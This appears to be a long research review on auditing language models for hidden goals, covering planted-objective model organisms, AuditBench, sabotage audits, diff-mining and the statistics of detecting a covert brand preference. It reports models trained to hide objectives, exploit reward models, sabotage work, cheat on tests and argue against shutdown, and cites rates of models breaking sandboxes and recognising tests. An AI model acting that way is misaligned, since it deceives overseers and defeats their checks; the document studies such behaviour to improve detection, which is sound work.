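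The effect of an edit can depend on how many layers it covers. Arghal and colleagues copied internal activity into GPT-OSS-20B from runs on grids where the agent or the goal square was in a different place, so that a different move was best. Copying one layer at a time never changed the model's move in 456 runs, although a classifier could identify the goal's approximate position from single layers. Copying all the layers at once always changed the move. In 144 control runs where the best move was the same in both grids, the move never changed.

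The failures show that information can be readable from a layer even when changing that layer alone doesn't change behaviour. The successes don't show where the model stores its goal, or whether it stores the goal separately at all, because replacing every layer's activity at the part of the prompt that describes the grid is nearly the same as giving the model a different grid.

A change in behaviour also has to go in the right direction. *ManipScope* (2026) replaced a robot controller's internal representations of the future with ones from a task with a different target. The commands changed, but random damage could also change them, and the study did not establish that the controller now favoured the other target. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a more specific effect, in which edits led an agent in a box-pushing puzzle to form and carry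 out a particular worse plan. The paper also tested, on other levels, whether edits could make the agent act optimally where it otherwise would not, which random damage would be unlikely to achieve.

There may also be no single representation to edit. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and tried to identify each network's task from its weights. Their classifiers did no better than chance. They conclude that goals are not directly encoded, which is too strong. Different weights can produce the same behaviour, so a goal may be hard to identify from the weights even when it is easy to identify in another way. Running each network on a few examples from both tasks would probably have shown which one it had learned.

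### Is a comparison always needed?

If a system's goal never changes, no formula that uses only the distribution of its behaviour can measure how much the goal affects that behaviour. To prove this, suppose two agents both move right nine times in ten. The first reads its goal from a switch that is set to right, and would move left nine times in ten if the switch were flipped. The second agent's switch is disconnected. Flipping the switch would therefore change the probability of moving right by 0.8 in the first agent and by 0 in the second. But as long as nobody touches either switch, both agents produce exactly the same distribution of behaviour, so any formula that uses only this distribution must give the same answer for both.

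This rules out any measure, existing or future, however long the record. An investigator could open the agents and see which switch is connected, but the wiring is informative because it shows what would happen if the switch were flipped.

Divergence and Fisher information require a comparison by definition, but this doesn't show that every other measure must. Algorithmic mutual information is stronger evidence because it was designed to describe individual objects, yet its value for any one record still depends on the choice of machine. It is still only one theory, and nobody has proved that every useful statement about a goal requires a comparison. The broader claim is only a pattern in the methods known so far.

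Some facts about a single system can be learned without an ensemble. For example, the agent moves right 90% of the time and its moves have an entropy of 0.469 bits, whatever other agents do. These facts describe its behaviour without attributing a goal to it. Attributing a goal involves a comparison with other possible goals, even when the goal can be read directly, such as "21 °C" on a thermostat's dial. A reader who trusts that label is assuming that the thermostat would behave differently if the dial pointed to 17 °C.

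Rajcic and Søgaard go further and argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because every measure describes the fit between a system and somebody's model of it. They are right that the results depend on the model, but this doesn't make the results subjective. A car's speed is also relative to something, usually the road, and two people who measure it relative to the road will agree. Similarly, two investigators who use the same utility function, environment and reference will calculate the same score for the mouse.

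Their objection is stronger against the choice of candidate goals. They ask whether a mouse that approaches cheese wants this particular piece, any cheese, or only to stop being hungry, and they imagine a mouse that is aware only of looking for something yellow. An investigator who tests that mouse only with yellow cheese could measure its goal-directedness precisely without learning whether it would also approach another yellow object, such as a lemon.

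## What do audits of models with planted objectives show?

Investigators can check whether a method identifies the right goal by trying it on systems whose goals are already known. AI researchers usually create such a system by further training a copy of an existing model to give it a behaviour or objective they have chosen. They call the result a model organism, after the flies and mice that biologists study in place of other animals. Auditors who don't know what the researchers planted then examine the model and report what they find. Planting different objectives in different copies also creates the variation in goals that a single deployed model lacks.

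### One hidden objective

Marks and colleagues described an early test of this sort in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second model that scores answers by how much people would like them. Reward models make systematic errors, and Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit these errors and conceal that it was doing so. Four teams of people then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench*. The teams' techniques included the sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into features that a person can often interpret.

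Because there was only one planted objective, it had no entropy, and the teams' reports carried zero bits of information about it. The result is still impressive if the teams would have said something different about other models, because they were unlikely to name such an unusual objective by chance. A team that accused every model of exploiting reward models would also have succeeded.

People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes AI agents that can replay it as often as needed. An agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and inspect its internal activity found the objective in 13% of attempts. Agents tended to fixate on their first hypotheses, so Anthropic ran many in parallel and combined their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. The data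 search and the interpretability tools were crucial. Anthropic had used this game while developing the agents, so the figures may not be representative.

Anthropic later reproduced the model organism using Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and released it publicly. The new version also concealed its objective during automated attempts to expose it.

### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger collection, with 56 models and 14 planted behaviours. Some resemble goals, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or trying to make users emotionally attached. Others are more like habits, such as becoming more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on.

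Every model in the main collection is a version of Llama 3.3 70B that plays a fictional AI model called PRISM-4. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways:

- Transcript training used 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour. The rest were ordinary.
- Document training used 40,000 invented reports of evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour.

Many of these models readily described their behaviour when asked, which would make an audit too easy. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore trained them further to keep it secret, again in two ways. One method taught the models to imitate answers that didn't reveal the behaviour, and the other, KTO, also penalised answers that did. Fourteen behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of hiding them make 56 models.

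The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It investigated each model until it had written 25,000 tokens (words or parts of words), then submitted ten guesses about the planted behaviour. A run succeeded if another AI model judged any of the ten guesses correct. Sheshadri and colleagues tested 13 sets of tools, running the auditor 16 times on each model with each set.

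| What the agent had in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Many samples of the model continuing plain text, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Many samples of the model writing the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many samples of replies whose opening words the auditor had fixed | 51.6% |
| Conversations from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
| Replies after altering the model's internal activity to encourage honesty | 22.3% |

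In the three best sets, a helper model wrote varied prompts and collected the results. When the agent had to write its own prompts for the same techniques, it did no better than with chat alone. The agent never used plain-text continuation in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

Tools that read a model's internal activity helped the agent identify some behaviours. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. With chat alone, the agent identified this in 1 run out of 16. Sparse autoencoders raised the figure to 8, because they showed features related to regulation and the agent then asked about AI policy. Activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's internal activity in words, raised it to 14.

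But useful evidence didn't always lead to the right answer. One planted behaviour was to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that produced only the answers needed to pass the tests. Sparse autoencoders showed features related to competitive programming, but agents then asked general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the cheating.

### What a success rate measures

AuditBench's success rate is the share of runs in which the auditor named the right behaviour. This isn't quite the same as how well the auditor told the models apart. Suppose an auditor had the list of 14 behaviours and submitted the same ten for every model. It would succeed in 10/14, or 71%, of runs, more than the best set of tools achieved. Yet its reports would carry 0 bits about which behaviour a model had, because they would be the same for all of them. (The real agent had no such list, so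 its task was much harder.)

With chat alone, the agent identified a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 runs out of 64. This is strong evidence that it could detect the behaviour if it seldom guessed animal welfare for the other 52 models, but no evidence if it guessed animal welfare every time. Calculating the goal information would require the agent's guesses for every model, including its wrong guesses. With 14 equally common behaviours, the goal information could not exceed log₂ 14, or 3.81 bits.

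Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, so the success rate also can't show how often an auditor would wrongly flag a model without one. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) included such models when they tested Anthropic's own audits in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data, but not to hide the sabotage from auditors. They added two models without this training. An automated agent held test conversations with all five, and a human auditor had two hours to review the results.

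The human auditor classified all five models correctly. He put the probability of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each of the other models. The agent's own reports and average scores exposed only one saboteur. The agent had correctly flagged individual conversations with the other two, but these made little difference to an average over thousands of conversations. Averaging over prompts also nearly erased the preference of the model that favoured brand X on one prompt in a thousand.

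The two innocent models also made the test harder, because they misbehaved more than the released version of Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5. According to Treutlein and colleagues, if the innocent models had behaved as well as the released version, the average scores alone would have exposed all three saboteurs, even with the saboteurs unchanged. An audit score therefore depends on the other models in the collection, as goal information does.

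### The same behaviour, planted differently

The AuditBench results varied greatly with how the models were trained. The average success rate across all sets of tools was 51.3% for models trained on documents and then on imitating discreet answers, but 22.2% for models trained on transcripts and then with KTO. In the second group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A researcher who had tested only the first group would have thought several tools much more effective than a researcher who had tested only the second.

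The harder models in these comparisons may have been harder only because they showed their behaviour less often. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They planted three harmless quirks in small language models: a set of false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. For each quirk, they used seven training methods and adjusted the amount of training until the models showed the quirk about equally often. They then tried to detect the quirks from the models' internal activity.

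Detection rates still differed widely, and the training method that made one quirk easiest to detect often didn't do the same for another. Retraining the cake models on the same data in a different order changed little, so randomness in training probably doesn't explain the differences. Generating new training data for the submarine quirk changed the results, even though the quirk was just as frequent.

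One of the seven methods was meant to reflect how a quirk might arise in practice. Szablewski and colleagues altered some of the data in a training stage that the model's developers had already used, instead of adding a new stage at the end. The resulting models were nearly always among the hardest to read with activation oracles and with a method that amplifies differences in internal activity. Learning a quirk by imitating another model organism's answers also made it harder to detect. Activation oracles identified the quirk in these models 16.3% of the time on average, compared with 41.1% in the models trained directly.

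Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, looked for an explanation in the damage that training can do to a model's other abilities. Two of the cake models from the *Lottery* collection showed the quirk equally often, but one had begun to repeat itself in ordinary conversation. Wang and colleagues examined both with the logit lens, a method that translates a model's internal activity into the words that activity makes most likely. Words about the quirk appeared more often in the undamaged model. Across 19 models from the collection, the logit lens also worked better on those that scored higher on a test of general knowledge (correlation 0.76).

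This need not conflict with the finding that more realistic training makes quirks harder to detect, because the two teams mean different things by realism. Szablewski and colleagues imitated a way a model might realistically acquire a quirk, while Wang and colleagues measured how closely the finished model resembled the original, so a model could be realistic in one sense but not the other.

The direction of the effect also varies with the goal. Wang and colleagues trained models to answer medical questions with one of three biases: diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis because the patient was a woman, choosing aggressive treatment because the patient was young, or prescribing low doses because the patient was Asian. They audited 163 of these models. Among models with the racial bias, the internal activity of those with more medical knowledge revealed more about the bias. Among models with the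 gender bias, the internal activity of those that were better at conversation revealed less. An auditor with only chat access did best on models whose written reasoning often mentioned the bias (correlation of 0.79).

Wang and colleagues point out that these correlations don't prove that preserving a model's abilities changes how easy the model is to audit. But their results make it unlikely that a single correction could convert scores from damaged models into scores for healthy ones.

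### What the auditor has to work with

Changing the information given to the auditor can change the result even when the audited model stays the same. In AuditBench, some agents could read conversations that Petri had already held with the model. With this access, the number of successful runs rose from 17 to 41 out of 64 for models that defer to users even when the users are wrong, but fell from 60 to 37 for animal welfare models. Agents with Petri's conversations questioned the models themselves about a third as often, and much of that questioning pursued suspicions taken from Petri, such as self-preservation.

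Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, studied this kind of dependence in ordinary models with no planted goals. Their results therefore measure how much of a behaviour an auditor can provoke, not whether it can identify a goal. They used Petri, in which one AI model invents a scenario to test another and a third, the judge, scores what happens. They averaged the scores of three judges. In one series of tests, the target was given an impossible programming task, and the judges rated how much it cheated on a scale from 1 to 10.

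When xAI's Grok 4.5 audited another copy of itself, the average score over 20 audits was 4.8. In two further sets of 20, the average fell to 1.3 when the auditor could also draw on a real codebase for its scenario, and rose to 9.1 when it had records of Grok's performance on a related test. The same model looked almost free of cheating or very prone to it, depending on the material its auditor had.

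The records came with a short summary of the related test. Most of the increase remained when Slater and colleagues supplied only the summary, so the auditor seems to have learned more from a description of cheating than from examples of Grok's own behaviour. The effect of the records disappeared when the researchers described cheating in different words. Neither resource had a consistent effect on the other two behaviours they tested, flattery under pressure and compliance with harmful instructions.

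In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave auditors codebases and other material from real deployments. This made the audits much harder to distinguish from real use but did not significantly change the rate of cheating. Slater and colleagues repeated the scenarios and scored cheating on both a ten-point scale and that study's yes-or-no scale. The material clearly reduced cheating on the ten-point scale for three of four pairs of auditor and target, but the reduction wasn't statistically significant on the yes-or-no scale. The two studies' results may therefore differ partly because the yes-or-no scale is coarser.

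### Do the results transfer to deployed models?

The main argument for planting goals is that researchers then know what an audit should find. If an audit of an ordinary model finds nothing, nobody can tell whether the model has no hidden goal or the auditor missed it. When Anthropic tested one of its auditing agents on ten planted behaviours, the agent found seven, and the researchers knew exactly which three it had missed. Anthropic's agents have also found unplanted behaviour in deployed models, including a tendency in Claude 4 that Anthropic calls the "spiritual bliss" attractor state. This is good evidence that the agents can find unplanted behaviour, but it doesn't show what share of it they find, because there is no complete list to compare with.

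Planted goals also provide a minimum standard for audits. The output of Treutlein and colleagues' sabotaging models sometimes included explicit statements of intent. An audit that missed those models could hardly be trusted to catch one that disguised its sabotage as honest mistakes.

Planted goals may, however, be easier to find than goals that arise in ordinary training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) presents the most direct evidence. It compared the internal activity of 33 model organisms with that of the models they were made from, while both read the first few words of unrelated web pages. The average difference often revealed the subject of the extra training. One organism had acquired a preference for cats from training only on lists of numbers, and the words that best matched the difference included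 "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". An agent with these clues was more than twice as good at identifying the general objective as one that could only chat with the models.

Minder and colleagues suspect that this happens because the extra training data share a theme, so the model learns to predict that theme everywhere. When they mixed in unrelated text, most of the trace disappeared, though in some cases the model also learned the planted behaviour less well. Later results give less support for this remedy. Szablewski and colleagues compared eight pairs of models trained with and without unrelated data. Activation oracles did clearly worse on the mixed version in two pairs, clearly better in two and about the same in four. Wang and colleagues found that mixing in ordinary conversations made the models' written reasoning less like the original model's in all six comparisons.

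Some of AuditBench's best tools may depend on similar traces. One of its models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. When it had to write the user's next message, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, a pattern it had learned in training. This led the agent to test how the model treated people from different companies, and the agent found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on the planting method. A model that developed similar favouritism gradually, from millions of varied conversations, might not invent such users. Plain-text continuation likewise worked best on the models trained on documents, which are plain text.

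Planted behaviours may also be unusually strong. AuditBench's agents easily found flattery and self-promotion because these appeared in the models' ordinary answers. In the *Lottery* collection, quirks that appeared more often were generally easier to detect, but the quirks also differed in other ways, so frequency may not be the reason.

Most of this evidence suggests that success rates on model organisms are too optimistic for deployed models, but they are not necessarily an upper limit. Wang and colleagues studied models that other researchers had trained to decide whether to buy a car according to a hidden rule. The training had rewarded answering only yes or no, and one of the models gave no reasons even when asked to explain itself, which made the rule harder to discover. A model with the same rule but without this damage might have explained it. So a method's failure on a damaged model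 organism is also weak evidence that it would fail on a deployed model.

I trust planted goals more for comparing audit methods than for estimating how often a method will succeed in practice. Even for comparisons, the methods need testing on models trained in many different ways, since the ranking can change. AuditBench's overall figures give equal weight to its four combinations of training methods, and Sheshadri and colleagues say that nobody knows which combination most resembles future models. If it is the hardest one, the 58% success rate of the best set of tools is far too high an estimate for those models.

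Changing the weights won't help if naturally arising goals are unlike all four. Szablewski and colleagues came closer to ordinary training by planting quirks in the developers' own data, but they altered only one late stage of training, in models with about a billion parameters. They expect quirks acquired earlier to be harder to detect, because later training would entangle them with everything else the model learns.

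## What can an audit of one deployed AI system claim?

An auditor of a deployed model may have only that model and a supply of prompts. Varying the prompts measures how the model's answers depend on them. By the chain rule for mutual information, a goal that never changes adds nothing to this measurement, even after a million answers. To say anything about a persistent goal, the auditor needs something from outside, such as a comparison system whose behaviour serves as the baseline, or an explicit set of hypotheses about how the model would behave with and without the goal.

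### A worked audit

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a shopping assistant secretly favours brand X. This preference is weaker than the one in the earlier brand example. When X and Y are equally good, a model that has the preference recommends X 60% of the time, and an ordinary model does so 50% of the time. The auditor starts with a probability of 1% that the preference is present. (That prior is open to all the usual disputes about priors, but the calculation needs one.)

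A 1% chance that the preference is present has an entropy of 0.081 bits, so the auditor can't expect to learn more than that about whether it is present, however many questions the model answers. A single answer gives 0.0003 bits on average. Based on these figures, the audit hardly seems worth running.

But if the model does favour X, each answer provides on average

0.6 log₂(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 log₂(0.4/0.5) ≈ 0.029 bits

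of evidence for the preference. To move the odds from 1:99 to 99:1, the auditor has to multiply them by 99², or 9,801, which takes 13.3 bits. That is about 460 answers. In a typical run, the model would recommend X 276 times and Y 184 times. Each X multiplies the odds by 1.2 and each Y multiplies them by 0.8, so together they raise the odds by a factor of about 10,500.

The expected information is low because the preference is rare. In 99 audits out of 100, the auditor starts out nearly sure that the model is ordinary and ends up slightly surer. In the remaining audit, the auditor finds the preference, which had a probability of 1%, and gains log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits. That audit contributes one hundredth of 6.6 bits, or 0.066 bits, to the average, which is most of the 0.081 total. The total doesn't measure how hard the preference is to find when it exists.

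The figure of 460 is also an average. The evidence from 460 answers varies by chance by about 6 bits either way, so around half of the audits of a model that favours X would still fall short of 99:1. For a 95% chance of reaching 99:1, the auditor needs about 960 answers. Weaker preferences take many more answers to establish, on average about 1,800 if the model chooses X 55% of the time and about 46,000 if it chooses X 51% of the time.

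### When the preference is rarely visible

Now suppose that the preference appears on only one prompt in a thousand, such as questions about kettles for camping. A random sample then has to contain about 460,000 prompts to include 460 relevant ones. Even that many is enough only if the auditor can recognise the relevant prompts and count the answers to those alone. An auditor who could also choose the prompts would need only 460, all about camping kettles.

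If the auditor doesn't know which prompts matter, the pooled answers show only a rise in X's share from 50% to 50.01%. Detecting that rise would take about 460 million answers. Asking each prompt many times takes far fewer. Before the audit, the probability that the preference exists and that a given prompt triggers it is one in 100,000. Raising that probability to 99% takes 23 bits, or about 800 answers to the same prompt. A thousand random prompts contain one trigger on average, but 37% of the time they contain none.

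| How the auditor asks | Answers needed, on average |
|---|---|
| Knows the trigger and repeats it | 460 |
| Samples prompts at random and recognises the triggers | 460,000 |
| Doesn't know the triggers, and asks 1,000 random prompts 800 times each | 800,000 |
| Doesn't know the triggers, and asks each random prompt once | 460 million |

Every row has the same goal, model and prior, and the same limit of 0.081 bits on the expected information. The effort the audit takes depends on what the auditor knows about where to look.

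### Where the 50% comes from

All these calculations assume that an ordinary model would choose X half the time, and the auditor can't confirm that from the audited model's answers. If ordinary models actually choose X 55% of the time, perhaps because reviewers like it, an ordinary model's answers will favour neither hypothesis and the audit will go on for a long time without a result. If they choose it 57% of the time, an auditor who still assumes 50% will need only about 1,150 answers, on average, to become 99% sure of a secret preference that doesn't exist, and further answers will make the auditor more confident of it.

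The smaller the effect, the more accurate the baseline must be. When an auditor is trying to tell 50.01% from 50%, a baseline error of 0.005 percentage points is enough to make the result unreliable.

An auditor can get a baseline without testing another model by randomising part of the question. For example, the auditor can write descriptions of two kettles and assign the names X and Y to them at random. The quality of the kettles then can't favour either name, so a model that ignores the names will choose X half the time. But a departure from 50% would show only that the name affects the choice, which could be because the model has learned that X has a good reputation. The method also works only when two options are interchangeable, so it can't provide a baseline for how often an ordinary model would object to its own replacement, or how warmly it would speak of its developer.

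The other way is to measure the baseline on a comparison system, which makes the baseline an estimate with its own sampling error. With 460 answers from each of two models, the difference between their rates has a standard error of about 3.3 percentage points, so the audit would usually detect a true gap of 10 points but not one of 3 points.

### The same model before further training

The closest comparison system is usually an earlier version of the same model. The two versions have the same architecture and most of the same training, which removes many irrelevant differences from the comparison.

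In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) make this comparison using logits, the scores a model gives every possible next token before converting them into probabilities. They run both versions on the same ordinary web text. At each position, they list the tokens whose scores the further training raised most, typically the top 100, and then count which tokens appear most often across the lists. They recommend using about the first 30 tokens of each of 1,000 texts, a small amount of text for a language model.

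One of their tests used the public reproduction of the model that exploits reward models, which has 52 planted false beliefs about what reward models prefer. The most frequent tokens included "AI", "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language. Two of the planted beliefs are that reward models favour recipes containing chocolate and that they penalise a particular feature of Kotlin code. Kocher and colleagues found tokens related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs without asking about any of them.

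This is a striking result for a method that takes so little computation, but the researchers already had the list of beliefs when they matched the tokens to it. An auditor who saw only the word "chocolate" would know that the training involved chocolate, but not what the model does about it. The token lists did help an AI agent that didn't know the answer. In tests on small models trained on false facts about baking, the agent identified the subject better with these lists than with the differences in average activity that Minder and Dumas's team used, even when two thirds of the training text was unrelated.

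The choice of text affects what the comparison reveals. When the two versions were run on multilingual text, words for colours were among the top tokens, which matched a planted belief about answers in Spanish. On school mathematics problems, "odds" was among the leading tokens, which matched a planted belief about how to write probabilities. Neither result appeared among the leading tokens for ordinary web text. The reference text is therefore a distribution over prompts, even though it is not used to ask the model questions.

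Training also changes things other than goals. In a Llama model trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, the leading tokens included "Hmm" and "Maybe". A developer's main training changes thousands of things at once, and a slight preference for brand X might be hard to spot among them. Kocher and colleagues can sort tokens into topics, and in one model this separated baking from computer code, but two planted topics are much easier to separate than thousands of natural ones.

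The comparison also can't reveal anything the earlier version already had. If the model learned to prefer X from favourable reviews in its original training data, both versions have the preference and their scores for X need not differ.

### A panel of other models

An auditor can instead compare the model with several others. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (Wu and Che, 2026) uses five models from different developers, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and audits one against a reference panel of the other four.

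First, they train one shared dictionary of 65,536 features, which they call an atlas, to reconstruct the internal activity of all four panel models while the models read the same text. They then freeze the atlas and find the linear combination of its features that best reconstructs the fifth model's activity. Finally, they train a sparse autoencoder on the residual, which is the part of that activity the reconstruction leaves out. Anything the fifth model has learned that the panel hasn't should appear in the residual.

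To test this, they planted three objectives in two of the models, Mistral and Qwen: advertising an invented dessert, defending the ancient theory that planets move on epicycles, and promoting the Flying Spaghetti Monster, a parody god. In all six runs, the top-ranked feature of the residual matched the planted objective. On Mistral, the best such feature ranked twelfth when they trained a sparse autoencoder on that model alone, and ninth when they compared Mistral with one other model. When they suppressed the six leading directions in the residual, the models stopped expressing the objectives entirely.

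Wu and Che ranked the features by how much more active they were in conversations that brought out the objective than in control conversations. To do this, Wu and Che needed to know which prompts would bring it out. The experiment is good evidence that an auditor can use the residual to locate the mechanism behind a behaviour they have already noticed, but weaker evidence that they could find a goal nobody suspects.

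They also examined Qwen without planting anything. The reconstruction distorted Qwen's predictions about seven times as much when Qwen was left out of the panel as when it was included. The residual contained features connected with emergency powers, suspending media during unrest, and putting law and order ahead of individual rights. Weakening these features reduced the share of law-and-order answers to a set of test questions from 100% to 42% and did not change answers about mathematics, recipes or the weather.

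The other four models all had Western developers. Wu and Che point out that with a panel of models more like Qwen, the same political framing might have become part of the atlas and no longer looked unusual, because the method counts anything that every panel member shares as normal. They therefore present the result as a fact about Qwen relative to this panel and these prompts.

### Hypotheses about particular behaviours

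Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, compare how readily models learn a suspected behaviour. They train each model on a few hundred blatant examples of it, but let only a small random fraction of the model's trainable parameters change. A model that already behaves this way in some unknown situation should start doing so everywhere sooner than one that doesn't.

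The first experiment tested five models, each with a planted behaviour that appeared only when the prompt implied that nobody would review the answers. One model argued against being shut down, for instance, and another left out obvious safety warnings. Ten standard attempts to make the models reveal these behaviours worked no better on them than on control models without the hidden behaviour. After training that could change 5% of the parameters, all five models showed their planted behaviour more strongly than their controls did.

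This method doesn't require the auditor to know the trigger, so it could avoid the search through hundreds of thousands of prompts. But the auditor has to know what behaviour to look for. The method also doesn't reveal the trigger, so a positive result doesn't show when the model would misbehave.

Kane and colleagues then first screened 13 Qwen3-14B versions of the AuditBench models against preregistered criteria. On prompts meant to trigger its planted behaviour, a model had to show the behaviour more than half the time. It also had to show it more often than the unmodified Qwen3-14B, by a margin whose 95% confidence interval lay entirely above 20 percentage points. Seven models passed. The method distinguished all seven from Qwen3-14B, even though the training examples were related to the planted behaviours but didn't match them exactly.

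Seven out of 13 is therefore the share of models suitable for the test, not the method's success rate. The six that failed the screen included the models that secretly favour Russia, flatter users or promote themselves. These behaviours are among the most similar to a preference for brand X, and nobody knows how well the method would work on them. The preference in the worked audit would also have failed the screen, because it raises X's share by only 10 points.

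The researchers also compared different behaviours in the same model. An earlier search through many prompts had found that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code that it can't have run, but no prompt had made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. When training could change only 5% of the parameters, the false claims about code reached 64% of the level they reached when it could change all of them, while the other two behaviours stayed at zero.

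A comparison between behaviours needs no second model, so in principle it could expose a goal that every available model shares. But some behaviours are harder to learn than others. None of the five models in the first experiment easily learned to stop partway through a list of tasks, not even the one that already did so in secret. An auditor who relies on control behaviours has to show that they would be about as easy to learn as the suspected behaviour. Kane and colleagues haven't established how often the method misses a behaviour or detects one that isn't there.

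*Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss* (Amram, 2026) comes closest to the arithmetic of the worked audit. The method uses a base model, which has been trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant. The auditor writes a one-paragraph description of the assistant under each hypothesis, and the base model calculates how probable each answer would be after each description. The auditor then adds up the log-likelihood ratios, as for the answers about kettles, using the base model's probabilities instead of the assumed 60% and 50%.

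In one test, a model's instructions said that it secretly wanted to harm the user but should act helpful for now. Amram removed every answer that looked at all suspicious. When a set of 30 answers from this model was compared with a set from the same model without the instructions, the total was higher for the set written under the instructions 94% of the time, where chance would be 50%. GPT-4.1 scored 48% when asked to judge the same answers, and the model that wrote them scored 36%.

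The method depends heavily on the list of hypotheses. With six candidates, it picked the right one 56% of the time from 30 answers, against 17% by chance. The vague description "a hidden intention" also picked out a model instructed to love owls openly, so that description seems to have detected mainly that the model had special instructions. An auditor can't include an ordinary helpful and honest assistant among several candidates, because that description comes out as the most likely under the base model for almost any answer.

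The totals also overstate the evidence, so an auditor has to correct them before using them to multiply the odds. Amram found that the correction requires sample answers from the audited model under each hypothesis. For a goal that came from training, this requires one copy of the model known to have the goal and another known to lack it. All the hidden intentions in these experiments came from instructions, so we don't yet know how well the method works on trained ones.

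### What developers compare their models with

When a developer releases a major model, it usually publishes a system card, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, compares the model mainly with Claude Opus 5, the version it replaces, and also with Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1, all of which are Anthropic's own models. Its summary reports, for example, that Opus 5.5 gave harmless answers slightly less often than Opus 5 and did at least as well on every test of resistance to instructions hidden in the material it reads.

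The comparisons for a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, include rates. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off environment for running code. Most of the tasks could be solved only by breaking out of the sandbox.

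| Model | Scenarios in which it used credentials or files outside the sandbox |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The fall from 39% to 3.1% is large, and a customer choosing between versions would want to know about it, but we can't infer from it what the five models have in common. Mythos 5.2 also said it suspected a test more often than other recent Claude models did, except Fable 5.2, which shares its underlying model. Some of the improvement might therefore appear only in tests, and Anthropic accepts that the suspicion makes behaviour in real use harder to predict.

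OpenAI follows a similar practice. According to its system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, however, does include a section of outside comparisons.

The number of test conversations also limits what a developer can claim. *Automated Behavioral Audit* (hugobowne) reports that Anthropic held 2,300 sessions with each model for that card, based on about 1,150 handwritten scenarios. If a goal were unmistakable in one such session in 1,000, there would be a 10% chance that it appeared in none of the 2,300. At one in 10,000, the chance would be 79%. Well-chosen scenarios can make detection much more likely, but only for goals that the scenario writers thought of.

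Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) relies more on explicit hypotheses. It distinguishes pervasive misalignment from misalignment that depends on context, and argues that severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Its four supporting claims concern Anthropic's experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the training that the current models received, and the results of their alignment assessment. The argument from earlier models is reasonable if those models were free of such misalignment, but it would fail to rule out a goal that Anthropic had missed in those models too.

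### Goals that the comparison shares

If an assistant shares a goal with the system used as its baseline, an audit can produce strong evidence against a goal the assistant actually has. Suppose that the assistant and its previous version both favour X and recommend it 60% of the time. An auditor who measures the baseline on the previous version will treat 60% as normal and, say, 70% as the sign of a secret preference. After 460 answers, 60% of them recommending X, the auditor will have 15 bits of evidence against a preference, and the odds of one will have fallen from 1:99 to about 1:3.2 million. The arithmetic is correct, but the auditor has only established that the assistant doesn't favour X more than its predecessor did.

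Shared goals are also the ones we should most expect. Successive versions of a model from one developer, like models that differ only in their random seed, tend to share whatever goals their training reliably produces. Models from different developers have less in common, but they are still trained on much of the same public text, and some are trained on each other's outputs.

Adding comparison systems helps only if at least one of them lacks the goal, which is a reason to choose systems that differ from each other. For the shopping assistant, a model from another developer would be more useful than three more versions from the same developer, although the auditor would have to rule out differences in style and ability as explanations. Random name swaps would be even more useful, because their baseline doesn't depend on how any model behaves. Most goals have no equivalent of a name swap,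 so an auditor can only say which systems the model resembles.

### What an audit report should state

Wu and Che recommend that reports on their kind of audit include the reference panel, how the auditors wrote the prompts and selected the features, and the interventions they made, with any side effects. More generally, a reader should be able to work out what the audit could have found. That requires four pieces of information, which the table gives for a version of the brand audit.

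| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Hypotheses | The assistant recommends X at the normal rate, or 10 percentage points more often. |
| Comparison | The previous version of the same assistant, which answered the same questions. |
| Prompt distribution | 960 questions in English, half about kettles and half about toasters, each asked once in a new conversation. |
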